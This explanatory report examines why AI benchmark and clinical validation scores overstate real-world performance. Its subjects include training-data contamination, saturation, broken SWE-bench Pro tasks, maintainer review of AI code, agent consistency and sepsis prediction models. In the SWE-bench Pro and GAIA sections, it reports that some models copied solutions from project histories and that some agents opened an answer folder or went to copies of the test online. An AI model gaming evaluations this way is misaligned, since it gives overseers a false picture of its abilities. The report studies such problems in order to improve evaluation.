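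The researchers found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. Standard filters would have caught few of them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of about half of another benchmark, ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since removed those copies.

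The researchers consider their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. However, a language model judged up to 500 candidates per test problem, so even a low rate of false positives could produce a false "duplicate" for many problems. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the matches to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is also less surprising given that one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which almost any large collection of code would include.

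To find out whether duplicates raise scores, the team trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half with no duplicates in the training. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", meaning the model improved on the benchmark but not on related tasks. The evidence that it didn't improve on related tasks is weak, because its accuracy on the detective puzzles was close to what guessing would give, both before and after the training.

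Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and some versions lowered the score. Training on duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the untouched half of MBPP, but also from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, so the model seems to have learned something about programming in general.

The team also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates, based on how often they occurred in Olmo's data. For each question in one half of MuSR, they put four rewritten versions into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

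If this happens in commercial models, deleting the leaked questions and scoring the rest doesn't fully correct the result. Suppose the leak in the opening example also raised success on the other four-fifths of the test from 60% to 70%. The reported score would be 75%, and an evaluator who dropped every leaked question would still report 70%.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their whole approach, that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training, and that a model that has practised its users' tasks can be useful even if it generalizes poorly to others. They also warn against reading their results as "debunking" what language models can do, because that could make people complacent about AI's near-term effects. Their claim is that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". They also don't think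 Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They could find its duplicates only because its developers had published the training data, and singling it out would give other developers a reason to keep theirs secret.

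## Does a near-perfect benchmark score show a dependable system?

Even when no questions have leaked, evaluators learn less about reliability from a benchmark as scores approach 100%. Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, one model gets six wrong and scores 97%, while another gets two wrong and scores 99%. The first model may really fail three times as often, but a difference of four questions could also be luck. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are too close to tell the systems apart.

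### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the five best scores on each one and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 if the top five models tie, 0.37 if the first and fifth scores are one standard error apart, and 0.02 if they are two apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9, which they call very high.

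The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of questions before taking the square root. The researchers divided by the square root of that number instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If the top five scores on such a test run from 95% down to 93%, the index is 0.70, and the benchmark just qualifies as highly saturated. By the usual formula, the same two-point gap would be six standard errors wide and the index would be almost zero. The researchers' ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29, because when they redid the calculation with the full number of questions, the order stayed roughly the same but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of five categories.

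The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so five models that all get 30% on a very hard test would still produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and use "saturation" only when the scores are also near the highest level the benchmark allows, but they admit the two are often hard to tell apart.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although many people expect private ones to stay useful for longer. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed anything short of a very large difference. The result is still plausible. Keeping questions private prevents leaks, but developers can prepare models with similar questions, and a model that has mastered a subject will do well on questions it has never seen. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this follows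 partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a task, saturation, where scores bunch near the top, may mean that the best models can do the task. Someone has to look at the questions to find out.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark meant to be harder and more realistic. The success rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

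An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so more of them may be broken.

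Three of the four common faults make models look worse than they are. Some tests require details that the description never mentioned, some descriptions leave out requirements that nobody could infer, and some descriptions suggest the wrong behavior. The fourth fault makes models look better, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. In about 180 other tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, the main fault tends to penalize correct work.

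A model that did exactly what every description asked might therefore score only about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so if the engineers were right, that model passed at least about 35 tasks by guessing, remembering or finding something the descriptions left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

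But the models did get much better at programming during those eight months, and the broken tasks can't explain all of the rise in scores. By the engineers' higher count, 249 tasks were broken and 482 were sound. A score of 23.3% means about 170 successes, so even if all of them were on sound tasks, the early models solved at most 35% of those. A score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, so even if the later models passed every broken task, they also solved 338 sound ones, or 70%. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled. Copied solutions could account for part of this, but other evidence also points to real gains. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. In November,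 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of audits and leak checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists. For SWE-bench Pro, a second score would have given an actual success rate on sound tasks instead of the rough bounds above.

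### Passing the tests and passing review

Even on a sound task, a success means only that the model's work satisfied the scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified requires a set of automated tests to pass. In real software projects, the maintainers who decide which changes go into the code also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

METR measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

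The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. The projects had originally accepted all of these changes, so METR treated 68% as the highest rate any author could expect from this panel and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the scores from automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

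The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Working backwards from METR's averages gives an adjusted gap of about 16 points at the lower end and 30 at the upper end. The gap is large in both cases, though METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the second kind counts as a failure depends on the user. Someone who will run a script only once may not care how it's written, while a company that will maintain the code for ten years probably will.

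METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for the error rate METR found hardly changed the results. OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct work, but its audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed.

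The main limitation is that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. METR says it isn't claiming that the models couldn't pass review, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The study also used old problems from three projects, and its maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

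A gap of 24 points can mean a much larger error in a forecast. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when automated tests judged its work, but about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but someone who relied on the first would expect the model to handle tasks several times longer than it could finish to a maintainer's satisfaction.

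Newer models still have trouble with this kind of standard. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include requirements that the instructions don't state, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the user mentions only one. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, wanted a test that current models would find hard, so these scores don't show how often the models fail on ordinary work. The standard may also be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted.

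Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies, including code for billing and tax calculations. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. The test had only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily have produced a very different score.

A maintainer's acceptance doesn't show that an AI agent's change is dependable either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compares 6,774 changes by AI agents that popular open-source projects had accepted with 5,044 human-written changes to the same projects in the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents made about 70% of the fixes to their own work, so the extra failures may have created less work for the maintainers than the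 higher odds suggest.

Automated tests suit work where a computer can check the answer, which is also where models have improved most. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An evaluator who knows only a model's programming scores could easily overestimate how well it does work that requires judgment.

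### Running the same task five times

In most of these tests, a score counts how many tasks a model completes, and says little about whether it would complete the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues, whose finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy came up earlier, ran every task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

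| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
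| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For the first consistency metric, the researchers take each task's success rate *p* and average over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can therefore differ widely in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has a consistency of 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.04.

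The score falls quickly as *p* drops below 1. A success rate of 90% gives only 0.64. Five runs also tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is, because an agent that fails one time in ten will often succeed five times in a row. On average, the measured score is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5:

| Success rate on a task | True consistency | Average score measured with five runs |
|---|---|---|
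| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |

An earlier version of the paper had the opposite problem. Its formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Outside readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers describe the correction on their dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

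With the corrected formula, the most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. Over five runs, a task with mixed results scores 0.36 if the runs split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two, so an overall score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. The least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time but has a consistency of 0.80, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

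Other dimensions improved more. Recent models break fewer rules. The least accurate agent broke at least one rule on about a third of tasks, and the most accurate did so on about 1%, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. Nearly all the agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse with reworded instructions.

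Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, also improved. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for this deliberately, but part of the improvement could be a side effect of higher accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task is badly calibrated if it succeeds 17% of the time and fairly well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time, even if it is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, is a better sign of that ability. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.75, so some agents can flag at least some of their likely failures.

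The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rises from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate. But about four-fifths of that rise comes from predictability. The combined score for all four consistency metrics differs by only 0.05 between the two agents.

The newest models on the dashboard, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are all clearly more accurate than earlier ones. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers haven't yet added Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not hold for the best agents now in use.

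While preparing the final version, the team also found that agents could open a folder containing the answers to GAIA, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answer every time seems both accurate and consistent. The team removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common websites.

The study has other limits besides using only two benchmarks. Its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might give different results. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. Developers often leave some on because it can improve accuracy, so agents in use may be less consistent than those in the study. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since someone who asks twice for birthday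 party ideas wants different answers the second time.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately because capability guarantees it only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Their argument weakens as accuracy approaches 100%, because higher accuracy limits how unreliable an agent can be. If an agent's true average success rate on a set of tasks is 98%, its outcome consistency must be at least 0.92, and its average chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row must be at least 85%. At 80% accuracy, those minimums are 0.36 and 17%.

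However, these minimums apply only to the tasks as they were worded in the test. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the most accurate agent on the dashboard completed about a tenth fewer tasks. If the same happened to an agent that scores 98%, it would fail on about 12% of tasks instead of 2%.

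## Why does medical AI do worse in hospitals than in its validation studies?

When a medical AI system moves to a new hospital, the patients may be older or sicker, the scanners may come from another manufacturer, and the disease may be rarer. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it is used on in practice. They look for it through external validation, which means testing the system on data from places or periods that developers didn't use to build it.

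### The disease rate and the meaning of a positive result

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its developer tests it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are right. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 5% have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 45 of its 140 positive results (32%) are right.

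| Patients who are ill | Positive results that are right | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |

The system tells ill patients from healthy ones equally well in all four rows. But when 5% of patients are ill, only about one alarm in three is right, and a doctor who expected nine in ten to be right may start to ignore the alarms.

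Many studies report a third measure, the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the disease rate or the score that triggers an alarm, so it is useful for comparing systems. But a system with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

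### Easy cases and missing images

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because some patients are easier to diagnose than others. Suppose a system detects 98% of advanced cases of a disease and 70% of early ones. If 80% of the cases in its validation study are advanced, its sensitivity is 92%. In a clinic where only 30% of cases are advanced, the same system has a sensitivity of 78%.

A model also scores higher when a study includes many healthy patients who are easy to identify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 hospital visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds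 of all the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. It is usually easy to score them lower than septic patients, which raises the overall AUC, but the patients doctors most need help with are harder to tell apart.

Researchers also make tests easier when they leave out poor images. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a systematic review of 35 studies, found that eight had excluded low-quality images and the other 27 reported nothing about image quality. Only two of the studies used prospective data, collected from new patients during the study. The rest used archives, where researchers can easily drop a blurred scan, while a clinic still has to decide what to do for the patient.

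### The model that recognized the hospital

A model can also score well by relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no medical connection to it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The classic example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each on new X-rays from the same source and from elsewhere.

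A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, the best internal result in the study. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the model could use the source of an X-ray to predict pneumonia. Ignoring the lungs and rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as riskier than every NIH one would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. The researchers also trained networks to identify the source of an X-ray, and these were right more than 99.9% of the time.

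Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at the two training institutions or ten times as common at one as at the other. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. The tenfold difference gave the model a shortcut that raised its internal score but didn't improve its performance in Indiana.

Performance didn't always drop at a new hospital. Models trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did worse on the other hospital's X-rays, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. But the Indiana results are imprecise because only about 38 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The margin of error on the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

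### How large the drop usually is

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. External performance was lower for 81% of the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a review of 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that allowed a direct comparison. In those studies, the average change in performance was a 6% drop, and changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% drop.

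The typical drop is therefore modest, though a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% still doubles the number of ill patients the system misses. These averages may also understate the drop, because most of the 535 studies included no external comparison, and researchers who expect their system to do worse elsewhere have less reason to test it there.

In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published between January 2022 and June 2025, and they still describe doubts about how well AI will perform at new hospitals as a major barrier to clinical use.

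Performance can also drop at the same hospital over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that looked for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on X-rays from the pandemic's first year and 0.67 on a set collected at the same institution almost a year later. The start of the pandemic also disrupted Epic's original sepsis model. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts jumped even though cancelled elective surgeries had left the hospitals with fewer patients.

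### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so Google and Thai doctors tested whether an AI system could grade photographs of patients' eyes.

The first test used archived photographs. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, reported that the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 73% and 98% for the screening programme's human graders. This was an external validation, since the system had been developed on other populations, but two choices made the numbers too high.

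The researchers excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the human grader, the system or both had marked them ungradable, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the system's performance. A panel of specialists reviewed mainly the images on which the system and the human grader disagreed, and the main analysis assumed that any grade they agreed on was correct. When the researchers had the panel check a sample of those agreements and adjusted for the errors it found, the system's sensitivity fell from 97% to 86% and the human graders' fell to 61%. The system still led by about 25 points, but it missed 14% of cases instead of 3%.

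Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. They studied how it fitted into the nurses' work and didn't measure its accuracy. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what busy clinics could provide.

MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients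 in two hours. But results that had taken up to ten weeks could arrive within minutes when everything worked, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients alone. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

A validation study that drops unreadable images can't reveal any of this. Suppose a system detects 91% of disease cases in the images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of all images. It then detects the disease on the spot in only about 73% of the patients who have it. The system refers patients with rejected images to a specialist, so it hasn't missed them, but some may not be able to take another day off work for the appointment.

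The system's accuracy on readable images mostly held up. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied its real-time use on 7,651 patients at nine ordinary Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. For retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study excluded patients whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Google helped fund it.

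Most of the trouble in Thailand therefore came from the photographs and the workflow, and little of it from misread images. The photographs and the workflow are hard to separate completely, because a dark photograph is a change in the data that a clinic can fix with a better-lit room. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the trial didn't prove the benefits people hope for, such as more patients turning up for treatment. More accurate screening won't save the sight of the people the system refers if their district has no specialist to treat them.

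Other eye-screening systems have done well in prospective trials too. Retinal Physician cites a 2018 trial with 900 primary care patients, in which a system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. But a system that does well in a first round of screening may do worse in later rounds. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, another study of Thai patients, found that cases were harder to diagnose at the second screening and that sensitivity was lower. One plausible reason is that the first screening had already found the obvious cases.

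The way people use a system affects its results even without a camera or scanner. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that medical chatbots identified health problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers described the problems to them.

### Epic's original sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used patients' records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic had built it with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

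Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past patients at their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined, which covered 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it would have flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

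Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms. Epic also noted that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

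A higher threshold would have reduced the number of false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Finding the 183 patients was a real benefit, since they had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. But the model flagged 6,971 patients to find them, or about 38 for each one.

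The better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used definitions closer to those of the US health authorities. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

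A later Michigan study measured how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and scored the same model three times, changing only which of its predictions counted:

| Predictions that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
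| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model's AUC on the same patients at the same hospital ranged from very good to no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from data showing that a doctor had already acted.

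The last row is a harsh standard because it counts a blood test for lactate as a sign of suspicion, and an alert that comes after the test but before antibiotics could still speed up treatment. But even when Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was only 0.55. Early prediction is also hard for any model. Between the second and third rows, the AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So perhaps three-fifths of the fall for Epic's model came from having less information early on, and the rest from losing the clinicians' clues.

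*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model's AUC in outside evaluations. The 0.47 is from Kamran and colleagues' last row. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation that reached 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, by using diagnostic codes to decide who had sepsis.

The hospital affects the model's performance, as well as the choice of outcome. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later study of four health systems, which applied one definition of sepsis everywhere, found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. So the hospital alone could move the AUC by 0.19, while the choice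 of predictions moved it by 0.25 between the first two rows of Kamran and colleagues' table. Epic's figures were 0.13 to 0.20 above the 0.63 in Michigan, and either effect could account for all or nearly all of that gap.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic said in June 2022 that it had changed the model to make it more accurate and its alerts more meaningful, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses a more flexible statistical method and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

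*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test of the revised model so far. The four-system study followed 227,091 hospital visits after the new model went into use. The new model performed better than the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the developer's figures were about right this time.

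All four systems had first retrained the model on their own patients, which removes much of the usual difference between the developer's data and the hospital's. Epic and the researchers also used the same definition of sepsis. The study's results don't separate the effects of these two improvements from the effect of the change in statistical method, or show how well the model works without retraining.

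For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it was tested on. But Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores during a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as cases that the model didn't catch, its sensitivity is well below 60%:

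| Health system | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity with those cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alert. Even so, a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would find that it caught fewer.

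The alert threshold needed to reach 60% also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting, which is one reason hospitals need to test the model on their own patients. Most alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

The new model's results also depend on how the outcome is defined. In Dutta and colleagues' test, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, and a developer could honestly report any of the three. That 0.09 spread is almost as wide as the 0.10 spread between Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

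The new model seems to depend less on clinicians having already acted. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, the AUC hardly changed. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. They also hid the scores from clinicians, so alerts couldn't have influenced who received a diagnosis. In Wong and colleagues' study, clinicians saw the alerts, which could have led them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis was no more common after the new model arrived than before.

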